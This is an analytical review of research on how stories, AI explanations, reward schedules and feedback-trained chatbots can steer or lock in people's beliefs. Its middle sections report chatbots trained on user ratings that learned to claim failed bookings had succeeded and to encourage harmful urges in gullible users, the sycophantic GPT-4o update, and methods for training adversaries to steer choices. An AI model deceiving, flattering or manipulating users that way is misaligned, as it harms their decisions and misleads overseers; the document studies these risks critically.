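Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory on 720 people, half of them acting as financial advisers and half as investors. Each pair saw a fictional company's record of good and bad years over a decade in which it had changed its chief executive once. The adviser told the investor when the change had happened and what the success rate had been before and after it. The investor then estimated the current rate, and a more accurate estimate gave them a better chance of a bonus. A third of the advisers also benefited most from an accurate estimate, a third from a high one and a third from a low one. Investors knew that advisers had these different incentives, but not which one their own adviser had.

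Investors' estimates moved in the direction that suited their advisers, even when investors knew that the adviser had seen only the same record. This is good evidence that framing alone can change a belief. In a version where advisers knew the true rate, investors whose advisers wanted a high or low estimate missed that rate by 15.3 percentage points on average. Their error was about 9 points larger when the adviser lied than when the adviser told the truth.

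Half of the pairs then played five more rounds, in which the investor chose between the adviser's story and a computer's. In four of them, Barron and Fries kept the computer's claim about the current rate the same and varied how well its account of the past fitted the record. Investors chose the adviser's story 7.8 percentage points less often when the computer's account fitted well. In the remaining round the computer gave the exact truth, but investors still chose the adviser's story 49% of the time, so they did no better than chance at recognising the truth. However, a third of these advisers had no reason to mislead them.

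A follow-up with 360 new investors is less favourable to the theory. Half saw an adviser's claim about the current rate along with the explanation for it, and half saw only the claim. On average, the explanation made the claim no more convincing. Poorly fitting explanations made it less convincing. The estimates imply that even the best-fitting ones brought investors less than one point closer to the claim. Much of the advisers' influence may therefore have come from simply stating a number.

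Barron and Fries also tried three safeguards, each with 180 participants. They told investors how the adviser earned the bonus, asked investors to form their own view first, or hid the company's record from the adviser. None brought the average investor closer to the truth. Disclosing the adviser's incentives did reduce the damage from lies, but it may also have made investors distrust honest advice, since about 30% of the messages from advisers with an incentive to mislead were true.

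The persuaders were human and the company was imaginary. Nobody checked later whether the investors still held their beliefs.

### Explanations from AI systems

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a paper by Li and Yin at the 2024 machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reports an early experiment on altered AI explanations. Participants made 15 yes-or-no judgments with an AI system's advice. Depending on their group, they judged whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. Each recommendation came with a display of how much each detail, such as age or occupation, had contributed to it.

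The researchers used data from earlier participants to learn how people respond to such displays. They then altered the displays to push decisions against particular groups, such as women or Black defendants, but left the recommendations unchanged. The altered displays were shown to 310 people and the standard ones to 603. On one of two measures, the altered displays made decisions significantly less fair in three of the four tasks, and the effect was marginally significant in the fourth, the toxicity task. Participants found the altered displays no less transparent or useful than the standard ones. When Li and Yin used the same method to encourage better decisions, accuracy rose in three of the four tasks.

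This is strong evidence that an explanation can change a decision when the case and the recommendation stay the same. But the altered displays misreported what the AI system had relied on, so this isn't purely an example of framing true facts.

Today's chatbots explain their answers in prose. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions each. Each question came with an AI system's answer and an explanation written by a language model. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

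| Ratings | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Based on the participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |

Participants based about 65% of their ratings on the explanation, and in those ratings the difference in trust between wrong and correct answers was not statistically significant. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones. Across all ratings, however, they trusted wrong answers about a third of a point less, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

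The near-equal scores are weaker evidence than they look. Participants chose their own reason for each rating, and those who noticed an error may have attributed their rating to their own knowledge. Fan and colleagues also showed every wrong answer with a persuasive explanation, so it is unclear how much trust the explanation added. They measured trust in an answer, and a participant could rate an answer as fairly trustworthy without coming to believe it.

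### Competition between explanations

In a courtroom or an election, people hear more than one explanation, which should limit how much any one persuader can sway them. Barron and Fries found some support for this. Advisers who faced a better-fitting rival story made less biased claims.

But competition doesn't necessarily lead people to the truth. Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider two persuaders who want opposite things and a person who will entertain any explanation. Each persuader has to offer a story that fits the facts better than the other's, and the best-fitting stories make the facts look inevitable. The person therefore learns nothing from the facts and returns to their prior belief. The investor in the first example would go back to a 50% estimate, as if the entrepreneur had no record.

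Telling people the true explanation may not help much either. If the investor knows it but is open to every alternative, a persuader can still raise the estimate to 99%. A false explanation that leads to the right estimate of 57% and fits the record more closely than the true one protects the investor better, because the persuader can then raise the estimate no higher than 76%. This puts honest experts at a disadvantage, since they have to admit that some of what happened was chance.

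An AI assistant may face less competition than this. A person who shows it a friend's messages may hear one explanation and compare it only with their own. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people can judge stories but can't invent new ones, so in their model a sole supplier of stories is powerful.

The assistant also talks to each user in private, so it can explain the same evidence differently to each one. In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, a broker wants two clients to invest in the same fund. One client thinks there is a 20% chance that the fund is good and the other 40%, and they read its past returns differently. The broker can persuade both with separate explanations, but no single public explanation works for both. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) argues that the computing resources, human or artificial, needed to produce persuasive messages affect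 when persuasion happens. Writing a separate explanation for each person used to take a lot of effort, but with language models it takes little.

Users can ask the assistant for the other side of the argument, but the same system then writes both explanations. An operator who favored one could have the system write a version of the other that fits the evidence badly.

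## The case that controlling rewards stops people from correcting themselves

People can check what an adviser tells them by trying things for themselves. Someone who hears that a restaurant is terrible, for example, can go and eat there. But people mostly repeat what went well the first time, so whoever decides which of their attempts go well can influence what they learn next.

People who repeat their successes become biased against any option that at first looks worse than it is. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the "hot stove effect". People avoid an option they underrate, so they don't find out that it is better than they thought. They correct the opposite mistake because they keep choosing an option they overrate and see how it turns out.

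Suppose a courier who gets jobs through an app tries waiting in two districts, six times in each. The north brings no well-paid jobs and the south brings four. If the courier started out treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

estimate = (successes + 1) / (tries + 2)

The courier estimates that the north pays off 1/8 of the time and the south 5/8. Suppose both districts pay off one time in four over the long run. Luck alone would produce such a bad start in the north and such a good start in the south less than 1% of the time, but a company that allocates the jobs could arrange this for every courier.

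A courier who always picks the district with the higher estimate will almost certainly never go north again. The estimate for the south will fall toward 1/4 as more results come in, but the estimate for the north will stay at 1/8 because the courier no longer goes there.

A more curious courier might use Thompson sampling, choosing each district with a probability equal to their confidence that it is the better one. At first this courier would go north only about once in 95 tries. Once their estimate for the south had settled near 1/4, they would go north about once in seven or eight tries and gradually discover the mistake. The company could prevent that by withholding good jobs whenever the courier went north.

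### Traps that nobody sets

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the term "learning trap" for a stable false belief that forms even with extensive experience. These traps can arise without anyone planning them. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, had people play a game set in a fictional city with four groups. In each of 40 rounds, participants asked a member of one group to help their business and earned a cent if that person did. In the main version, members of every group helped 90% of the time.

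Participants who chose their own helpers approached their favourite group 22 times on average and their least favourite five times. Afterwards they estimated that the favourite group would help 86% of the time and the least favourite 42%. Other participants, whom the program paired with each group ten times, gave average estimates ranging from 76% to 93%. Ranking the groups separately for each participant accounts for some of the spread in both conditions, but the spread was much wider among those who chose.

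A larger replication, with about 500 people in each condition, found a smaller difference. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates was 32 points for people who chose and 22 for people the program paired at random. In another condition, participants saw only the choices and results of an earlier player, and their estimates ranged from 89% to 54%. The lopsided sample was enough to mislead people who had no control over it, which suggests that a person can fall into a learning trap through someone else's choices.

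### Training an AI system against a model of people

The founding experiment on AI systems that exploit such weaknesses came from Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. Their method had four steps:

1. People did a task under ordinary conditions while the researchers recorded their choices.
2. The researchers fitted a neural network to these records so that it could predict a person's next choice from everything that had happened so far. They called this network the learner model.
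3. They trained a second AI system, the adversary, by trial and error against the learner model. The adversary scored points when the simulated person did what the researchers wanted. Training it on live participants would have taken far too long.
4. New participants did the task with the adversary in control. In two of the three tasks, the learner model followed each participant's choices and passed its picture of them to the adversary.

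In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right. A smiley face meant they had earned a cent and a sad face meant they hadn't. The adversary tried to make them prefer one side, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each side over 100 rounds. It also had to set each round's rewards before the participant chose. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time.

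Simulations showed how the adversary did this. It first rewarded the target several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled there, it used up the other side's rewards in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that side. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, saving the remaining rewards for later, and briefly rewarded it more often if the person strayed. Some simulated people tended to return to the target right after an unrewarded try on the other side, so for them the adversary placed a reward on the other side in the next round.

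The second task tested attention. Participants saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common kind (90% of them) and do nothing for the rare kind. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and received no information about the individual participant. It moved more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people were more likely to slip. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The method can therefore find a weakness in attention, but this result has little to do with belief.

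The third task was a ten-round game of trust. In each round the participant received 20 units of money and could invest some with a partner. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible played the partner's role against 209 people. It returned a lot at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. The same method can also be used for fair ends. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary to make the two players' earnings equal, it left a smaller gap between them than the random partner did.

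This third game comes closest to steering a belief, because how much people invest depends partly on what they expect their partner to do. But the researchers measured investments and didn't ask participants whether they trusted the partner.

People differ in how easily rewards can steer them. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) fitted very small neural networks to individuals' behaviour in the two-square and key-pressing tasks. It classed 36% of people as resistant, and they had been nearly indifferent between the options beforehand. A person's starting preferences predicted how far the adversary could move them (r = −0.60), so an operator could in principle identify easier targets in advance.

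### The Choice Engineering Competition

The two-square task came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (*Nature Communications*, 2019). They wanted to know whether quantitative models of learning could steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. Each entry had to draw people to a target side over 100 choices while assigning 25 rewards to each side. Participants never saw whether the side they didn't choose held a reward.

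Entrants could submit a static schedule, which fixed every reward in advance, or a dynamic one, which assigned each reward based on the person's earlier choices. Dan and Loewenstein first ran simulations with a Q-learner, a simple model that keeps a running estimate of each side's reward and usually picks the side with the higher estimate. Schedules designed for the Q-learner worked well on it, but those designed for a different model of learning did worse than a rule of thumb.

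The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) built the winner, a dynamic algorithm described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. It relied on the idea that people are drawn to regularity and did not use a quantitative model of learning. The 262 people who played against its two nearly identical versions chose the target 69.8% of the time.

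The algorithm rewarded every second choice of the target for the first 11 rounds, then every third, fourth and fifth choice as the game went on. From round 61, rewards became more frequent again. Participants could work out each pattern, but then it changed. If they tried the other side, the sequence stopped, and it started again only when they had committed to the target. Ten unrewarded choices in a row triggered an easier version.

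The algorithm still had to put 25 rewards on the other side. It placed them in rounds when the target was also due to give a reward, since someone following the pattern had least reason to look elsewhere then. It left any remaining rewards for the end, when many participants had stopped exploring. People who did try the other side often found nothing, so in their experience it gave fewer rewards per try. As they chose it less, the algorithm could place more rewards there without their finding them, which gave them further reason to avoid it.

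Participants earned about 25 cents on average, which is what they would have made by choosing at random. Those who chose the target 40% to 60% of the time earned about 28 cents, compared with 24.6 cents for the others.

It isn't clear how much of this was due to regularity. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have liked the pattern itself, the feeling of control or the lower risk. The algorithm also started with frequent rewards on the target and hid those on the other side, as the adversary in the 2020 experiment had done. That adversary wasn't built to favor patterns, yet it got almost the same result.

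| Schedule | Who was choosing | Choices of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: the target's rewards first, the other side's last | Simulated Q-learner | 55% |
| Static, designed for the Q-learner | Simulated Q-learner | 64% |
| Static, designed for a different model | Simulated Q-learner | 53% |
| Dynamic, designed for the Q-learner | Simulated Q-learner | 70% |
| Dynamic, designed for a different model | Simulated Q-learner | 52% |
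| Best static entry in the competition | People | About 65% |
| Winning dynamic entry | People | 69.8% |
| Adversary trained by Dezfouli and colleagues | People | 70% |

The figure for the best static entry is an estimate. The two versions of the winning algorithm beat that entry by about five percentage points, with confidence intervals from two to eight. The static schedule, which was the same for everyone, therefore achieved about three-quarters of the winner's effect, measured from the 50% expected if people had no preference. Watching each person's choices helped, but an operator could steer people a good deal without doing so.

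According to Technion UK (2025), the organisers' analysis, published that year, showed that mathematical models can influence choices more effectively than psychological intuition. The success of an intuitive dynamic algorithm doesn't contradict this, because the algorithm had information about each participant that no static schedule could use. It is fairer to compare that algorithm with the 2020 adversary, which was also dynamic but came from a model fitted to data. Although the participants were different, the two results are nearly equal.

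### How firmly the trap holds

*The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people keep a false belief when they are free to test it, which steering their choices for 100 rounds doesn't show. Participants drew coloured balls from two bags with identical contents, three balls of one colour for every one of the other. For the first 16 draws, the computer chose the bag, taking 12 balls from one and four from the other. This led participants, on average, to believe falsely that the common colour was more likely to come from the bag they had seen more often. They then chose the bag themselves for another 84 draws.

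In one experiment, a ball of one colour earned points and the other earned nothing. When the common colour earned points, participants at first thought it was 10 percentage points more likely to come from the familiar bag. After the free draws, the difference was 4 percentage points and no longer statistically significant.

In the other experiment, people lost points for drawing one colour of ball and lost nothing for drawing the other. When most balls were the safe colour, the difference fell only from 9 points to 7 and remained significant. When most balls lost people points, it fell from 14 points to 1. So the false belief lasted when people usually avoided a loss. Vanlooy and colleagues suggest that these people credited their own choice of bag and so kept thinking the other bag was worse. However, an error of 7 points is small, and the researchers caution against comparing the two experiments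 directly. Earlier experiments that combined gains with losses also found that false beliefs persisted when most outcomes were good.

One remedy is to show people what the option they rejected would have paid, but they may not make full use of that information. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017) reports two experiments, with 20 participants each, in which people tended to disregard results suggesting they had made a mistake. The researchers think this tendency may help beliefs in general survive contrary evidence. If so, people could still resist evidence against their beliefs once they are able to see it.

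Exploring more also helps. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports three studies of a task in which avoiding losses leads to wrong conclusions. Preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned better how the task worked. But exploration has a drawback. Denrell and March point out that people who learn more slowly or remember less reliably are less likely to reject a good option too soon, but more likely to persist with a bad one.

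Other people can do some of the exploring. In the simulations in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, somebody was more likely to try the alternative in a larger group, and the others could then learn from the result. Couriers who compared notes might soon find out that the north wasn't so bad, but an app that allocated jobs differently to each of them would make their experiences harder to compare.

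### From payoffs to other beliefs

The games with squares, bags and helpers all concern how well an option pays or how likely an outcome is. Most beliefs that people argue about are of a different kind. For example, no one can learn whether a vaccine is safe by earning a cent for clicking on the left.

The rule of equal rewards also matters. A real company could permanently send couriers more well-paid jobs in the south, and their belief that the south pays better would then be true. They would be wrong only if they also concluded something further, such as that hardly anyone in the north orders food.

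Rewards could affect other beliefs by changing where people look for information. Someone whose first few visits to a newspaper are disappointing may stop reading it and miss reports that would have corrected them on many subjects. This form of lock-in is a plausible extension of the hot stove effect, but none of these experiments tested it with real news sources.

The stakes were also tiny. Participants in the competition received a flat 40 cents plus a cent per reward, so splitting their choices more evenly would have earned them only about three cents more. People have more reason to check whether they are mistaken when their health or savings are involved, and they can usually consult other sources, whereas the algorithm controlled every reward in the game. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that their result may weaken outside the laboratory, though they expect a better-tuned algorithm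 to produce a stronger bias in the same task. The bias they produced was 1.16 standard deviations. A meta-analysis they cite put the average effect of nudges, small changes in how choices are presented, at 0.04 after correcting for the tendency to publish only positive results.

A chatbot mostly gives praise and agreement rather than money. Earlier models treated its agreement as evidence, but agreement may also work as a reward. A 2021 experiment by Reggev, Chowdhary and Mitchell, described by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, offers some support for this. People gave up money to see information that confirmed a stereotype over information that contradicted it, and the confirming information activated brain areas associated with reward. This suggests that some people value confirmation enough to pay for it, but it doesn't show that a chatbot could use agreement to keep them away from other sources.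 The two-square task doesn't show whether agreement works as a reward either, because each smiley face was worth a cent.

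## The case that beliefs can lock in without anyone intending it

Users' approval also shapes chatbots, because developers use it as a reward in training. A chatbot that earns approval by agreeing with people will agree more often, whether or not its developer wants that. An early forum essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, warned that training on naive customer feedback would tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and lock in their misconceptions, even if nobody set out to build a persuasive system.

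### How approval turns into flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains updates to ChatGPT:

1. Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict text, and train it further on good answers written by people or by other models.
2. They give the model a prompt and have it write answers.
3. They rate the answers using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.
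4. They adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to produce highly rated answers and less likely to produce the others.

People can't rate every answer, so developers usually train a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then predicts which answers they would prefer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct it. If every agreeing answer earns one reward and every correction another, their result comes down to a multiplication of odds:

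odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (odds that raters prefer agreement)^*β*

Here *β* is how hard the training pushes the model toward high rewards. If a model starts out agreeing with the false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1), training with *β* = 1 raises the model's agreement to 27%. With *β* = 5, agreement rises to about 65%, so a mild preference among raters can produce a model that agrees most of the time. If the raters had instead preferred correction 60% of the time, training with *β* = 5 would have cut agreement to about 3%.

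The training amplifies whatever the raters favour, but it can only amplify agreement with a false belief if the model already agrees some of the time. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that answers agreeing with the user often received different rewards from answers correcting the user, and that these differences changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

### Changing the user to win approval

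An answer can also earn approval by changing what the user believes or does. Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, talk to users simulated by language models, which gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

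In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the error. They tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to make them doubt that they wanted the trip, for example by bringing up the weather in New York. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

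The chatbot's answers varied at random, the misleading ones got better ratings, and training made them more common, although nobody had told the chatbot to mislead anyone. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines deception in AI systems by this kind of effect, a false belief that leads someone to act in a way that benefits the system, and doesn't require intent.

Most real users would not reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues also tried a mixed population in a therapy-like setting, where only some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful urges. These users' background descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The trained chatbots often did no worse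 than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers wrote the rules for how simulated users gave feedback, and they describe the setting about harmful choices as unrealistic. The experiment shows what behavior training will produce if some users reward manipulation, but not how many real users do. It also didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs lasted.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

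OpenAI ran into a milder form of the problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI changed the system prompt in response on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

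The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests checked for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users and released the update. User approval had helped to produce the flattery, and OpenAI then treated that approval as evidence that the update was good.

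OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. The episode is strong evidence that a company can make a chatbot more sycophantic without meaning to. It provides little evidence about lock-in, since the update lasted only a few days and nobody measured users' beliefs.

Chandra and colleagues used the cases of Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks to motivate their model of delusional spiralling. Both men came to hold false beliefs during long conversations with ChatGPT. Torres, an accountant, became convinced that he was trapped in a false universe, and Brooks, a corporate recruiter, thought he had made a major mathematical discovery. Brooks's conversations took place in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, so that version of the model can't explain his case. ChatGPT affirmed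 both men's beliefs as they grew, which fits the idea that sycophancy contributed. But two cases can't separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in the men's lives, so nobody knows what they would have come to believe without it.

### Sycophancy in current models

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question how much of the problem comes from human approval. They tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training, so they could compare each model just before and after preference training, which uses choices between pairs of answers.

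| What the test counts as sycophantic | Before preference training | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 51–61% | 45–64% | 43–68% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion (50% is neutral) | 80–92% | 82–92% | 92–94% |
| Validating the user, avoiding direct advice or accepting the user's premise | 75–84% | 74–88% | 74–87% |

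The ranges cover the three models. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, and the training data that seemed to contribute most to it were example answers from that earlier stage.

This weakens the claim that approval ratings are the main cause, at least in small models, but doesn't rule them out as a contributor. In all three models' preference data, the answers marked as better were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones, as Shapira's account would predict. Many of the example answers also came from larger commercial models that had gone through preference training, so people's approval may have shaped the small models indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this. If sycophancy comes mostly from example answers, it is still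 unintended, but removing thumbs-up ratings won't get rid of it.

The scores also need careful interpretation because researchers count different things as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) points out that the standard tests do not separate acknowledging a person's worry from endorsing an unsupported claim. A reply that comforts someone afraid of vaccines and then tells them the vaccines are safe could score as sycophantic on emotional validation without supporting a false belief. Sycophancy also varies with the subject. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, it was nearly twice as high when users wanted confirmation of an inflated view of themselves as when they proposed something unethical.

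### A loop that runs through everyone

Qiu and colleagues consider a feedback loop that runs through a whole population rather than between one user and one chatbot. Developers train models on what people write and prefer, and the models repeat those views to millions of users. The users become more confident in the views, and developers train the next models on what those users write. Users rely on the models' answers, and models are trained on the users' writing, as if the two were independent sources, although each partly repeats the other.

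In their formal model, everyone is trying to estimate an unknown number. In each round, each person takes a new measurement, which is correct on average but contains random error. Each person keeps two estimates. The private estimate is the average of their own measurements. The aggregate estimate also includes what they hear from others, and it is the one they act on and share:

aggregate estimate = (private certainty × private estimate + trust × other's certainty × other's estimate) / (private certainty + trust × other's certainty)

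Certainty here means precision, which grows as measurements accumulate. A trust of 0 means ignoring the other party, 1 means taking their stated certainty at face value, and anything above 1 means treating them as more reliable than oneself.

The trust matrix records who trusts whom. With one AI system and two users who don't talk to each other, it looks like this:

| | in the system | in user A | in user B |
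|---|---|---|---|
| The system's trust | 0 | *λ*₁ | *λ*₁ |
| User A's trust | *λ*₂ | 0 | 0 |
| User B's trust | *λ*₂ | 0 | 0 |

The value of *λ*₁ represents how strongly the system learns from each user, and *λ*₂ how much each user trusts the system. If there are *N* agents in all, one system and *N* − 1 users, Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs fail to settle on the truth when:

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1

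With 101 agents (100 users and the system), a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for beliefs to lock in. Suppose each user holds one unit of certainty. The system counts a tenth of each user's unit and ends up with ten units. Each user then counts a tenth of those ten, which adds one unit to their own belief. Users mistake this returned certainty for new evidence. If the trust is 0.2 each way, four units come back for every one sent, and after a few more rounds the returned certainty far outweighs anything the users measure.

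A large population doesn't guarantee lock-in, because people may give each opinion less weight when they hear more of them. Qiu and colleagues observe that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a private conversation with five friends.

### One user and one system

With a single user, *N* − 1 is 1, so beliefs lock in only if the product of the two trusts exceeds 1. If the user gives the system half its stated weight, the system must give the user more than twice the user's stated weight for that to happen. Even if each gives the other exactly the stated weight, the product is only 1, and the user still reaches the truth, though with too much confidence along the way.

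For an individual, ordinary trust in a chatbot therefore isn't enough to cause lock-in by this route. At least one side has to defer too much to the other. A sycophantic system might do so, since it gives the user's opinion too much weight as evidence, and so might a user who regards the system as an oracle. But someone who gives the system only a small weight, and whose beliefs wouldn't lock in if they were its only user, can still be part of a population that locks in. They can't easily tell, because the certainty that reaches them has come from many other people.

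The theorem is ambiguous about which belief goes wrong. The proof in the appendix tracks the aggregate estimate, but the theorem as printed uses the symbol for the private estimate. The private estimate can't be the one that goes wrong, because the average of more and more independent measurements approaches the truth however much people trust each other. So each user's own measurements, taken alone, would eventually give them the right answer, while the belief they act on stays wrong.

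The final estimate may not be very wrong, though. The theorem establishes that the aggregate estimate almost never settles on exactly the right value, but the permanent error could be small. Qiu and colleagues do not report the size of this error, but it follows from the model's equations. With one user and a system that has no measurements of its own, if the product of the trusts is 1.1, the user's final error is typically about 15% of the error in a single measurement, which is as good as averaging about 42 measurements. If the product is 4, the figure is roughly 60%. In both cases, the earliest measurements dominate the result and later ones stop making any difference, while the user's certainty keeps growing. This meets the test of resisting contrary evidence, but a user whose early evidence was good would be locked in close to the truth.

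### Simulated groups and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy held an opinion, taken from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, on a question such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", another copy of the model whose views came from the group, and then revised their opinions. The group converged on all four questions, each time near one extreme of the opinion scale. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the US Supreme Court earlier, opinions were split at the start and tightly clustered after 200 rounds.

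The instructions account for some of this. They told the copies that the authority had expertise, assigned them a level of trust in it and required them to take an unambiguous stance. The copies received no new facts about the world, so the simulation shows that a group can come to agree through a shared source, but not that it would keep its view against contrary evidence. Qiu and colleagues say future simulations should test this.

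They then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They sorted the ideas in users' messages into a tree, with related ideas on neighbouring branches, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen ideas tended to be in the tree. Their main analysis covered ideas about morality, politics and religion.

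| Comparison | Diversity of users' ideas |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 users over time | Fell |
| GPT-3.5-turbo users over time | Rose |
| Trend after each of three switches to a newer model version | Turned downward each time |
| The same heavy users after more switches | Fell on all six measures, significantly on two |

The rise among GPT-3.5-turbo users also appeared across all subjects after the researchers removed messages that looked automated. They suggest people may have been learning to use the models for more things. People may also have moved specialised tasks from one model to the other, though the researchers doubt this explains the difference on moral and political subjects. Among light users, diversity rose with use, perhaps because those who got little out of the model stopped using it.

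The downturns at version switches are the most interesting result because most other influences on users change gradually and shouldn't bend the trend on a particular day. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent human writing. For example, it may be better at certain tasks and so attract a narrower range of requests. One of the three downturns was also much less clear on other measures of diversity, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the downturns occurred.

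A more basic problem is that the hypothesis is about beliefs, while the measure tracks which subjects people raise. People can discuss fewer subjects without changing their minds about any of them. WildChat therefore offers some early evidence that new models narrow what people talk about, but almost none that anyone's beliefs became fixed.

### The trust trap

A system that adapts to each user no longer pools everyone's views, but it could create a different problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), describes how this could happen. Its model concerns people's values more than their factual beliefs, though the same reasoning could apply to any view that ought to change as the world does.

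Each simulated user has a personal assistant that keeps a profile of the user's values, and four things happen at every step:

1. The world changes a little, so the values that would serve the user best change too.
2. The user learns from experience and moves part of the way toward those values.
3. The assistant behaves in line with its profile, which pulls the user back toward what they used to think.
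4. The assistant updates the profile, but with a delay.

Users decide how much to rely on the assistant by how well its profile of them matches their current values, without considering how well it matches the world. If the user and the assistant both fall behind changes in the world, they still agree, so the user sees no reason to stop relying on it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

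At their model's default settings, a user without an assistant stays 20 steps behind a steadily changing world. An assistant with a moderate pull doubles the lag to 40 steps, and one with four times that pull raises it to 100. In both cases, the assistant's profile of the user is only ten steps behind the user. Users notice this ten-step gap, which stays the same while their harmful lag behind the world grows, so they go on relying on the assistant almost all the time. In the model, sycophancy makes this worse by hiding part of the gap that users would otherwise notice.

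Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden change in the world. Users with a weak assistant recovered quickly, while those with a strong one seemed stuck for the rest of the run. Under the model's equations, however, they would eventually recover. With the strong assistant, the distance left to cover halves about every 89 steps, compared with about 14 for a user on their own. This is a long delay rather than permanent lock-in if the world then stays still, but the user never catches up if it keeps changing.

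The proposed remedy is an assistant that influences the user less when the user's values no longer fit their circumstances, and that updates its profile of the user faster. Such an assistant would have to know what the user ought to value in the new circumstances, which the model's equations take as given. The model also assumes that assistants pull people toward their past selves. It isn't based on experiments with people, so it identifies a risk in the design of personal assistants but doesn't show how large that risk is.

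### Whether outside evidence breaks the loop

One objection is that people have sources of information other than AI. They check facts, talk to each other and see for themselves how things turn out. AI systems can also increasingly learn from sources other than human opinion, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Qiu and colleagues agree that these forces pull people and AI systems away from lock-in, but say it is still an open question how the forces interact with the feedback loop.

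Part of the answer is in their own model, where users receive fresh, independent evidence in every round, forever, and their beliefs still lock in if trust is above the threshold. The users' own evidence grows by the same amount each round, while the echoed certainty multiplies. More evidence of the same kind therefore won't break the loop, although better evidence at the start would leave people closer to the truth. The loop breaks when trust falls below the threshold, or when people stop counting the echoes as evidence.

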